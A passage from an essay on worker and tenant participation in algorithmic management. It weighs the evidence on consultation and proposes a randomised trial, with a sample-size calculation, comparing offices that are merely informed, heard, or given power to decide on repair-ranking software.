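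Some employers may see consultation mainly as a way to overcome opposition. When the OECD asked managers why their firms had not adopted algorithmic management, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, in five of the six countries. Some of that resistance may come from fear of change, but some may come from staff who have noticed a real problem. If consultation wins those staff over without fixing the problem, it removes a safeguard.

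The evidence could also understate the benefits of participation. Most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed gave people little influence, so a disappointing result from one of them would be weak evidence about a panel with a veto. Participation may also prevent problems that never appear in the data, as when managers decide not to propose a harmful system because they know the works council would object.

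### A trial of being heard and having power

A randomised trial could separate the effect of speaking from the effect of being able to decide. Suppose a national housing agency is about to offer the repair-ranking software to its local offices. It assigns each office by lottery to one of three groups:

| | Informed | Heard | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with a specialist | Three days | Three days | Three days |
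| Evidence | The office's own test results | The same | The same |
| Role of coordinators and tenants | Learn and ask questions | Also recommend whether and how to use the software | Also decide whether and how to use it |
| Final decision | Manager | Manager, who must reply in writing | Panel of coordinators and tenants |

All participants get the same pay, time and information. Otherwise, a benefit in the offices in charge might come from better training rather than from the power to decide. Comparing the informed offices with the heard offices shows the effect of making recommendations and receiving a reply. Comparing the heard offices with those in charge shows what the power to decide adds.

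The researchers would need to record how often managers follow the panels' recommendations. If managers nearly always do, panels that only advise already have considerable influence, and giving panels the final decision may add little. The difference should be larger if managers usually ignore the recommendations.

Giving a panel power might also improve results because the panel chooses a better threshold, or because its members work harder to make their own choice succeed. To distinguish these effects, the agency could add a fourth group of offices. Each would receive the settings chosen by a panel in another office, and its own coordinators and tenants could comment only afterwards. The researchers would have to be honest with them about this arrangement. The paired offices would then use the same settings, but only one would have chosen them. The comparison would be imperfect because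 settings that suit one office may suit another less well.

The main outcome should matter to tenants, such as the share of urgent repairs done within a day. Reviewers who don't know which group an office belongs to could check a random sample of rankings for errors. The researchers should also measure staff workload, complaints and the cost of the panels, and ask people whether the process was fair. A follow-up after a year would show whether any early enthusiasm had lasted.

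Some panels in charge will probably reject the software. The researchers must keep those panels' offices in the comparison, because the power to refuse is part of what the trial is testing. Otherwise, they would be comparing only the offices whose panels accepted the software with all the others. They should also publish their plan in advance and commit to releasing the results, whatever they are.

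The trial would need many offices, because each panel makes one decision for a whole office. A standard approximation, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, is:

offices per group ≈ 16 × (usual spread between offices ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

If the share of urgent repairs done within a day typically varies by 10 percentage points between offices, the agency needs about 64 offices in each group to detect a difference of 5 points. The three main groups would need 192 offices in total. If the previous year's records account for half of the variation between offices, the total falls to 96. A single city could not run such a trial, but a national agency or a vendor with hundreds of public customers could.

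Unions could help recruit participants. *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* describes a randomised field experiment on how workers and algorithms can collaborate, conducted with one of the largest delivery riders' unions in Asia. Managers might be harder to recruit, because every office would have to agree before the lottery to accept a panel's decision, even if the panel refused the software. The results would apply most directly to organisations willing to make that promise.
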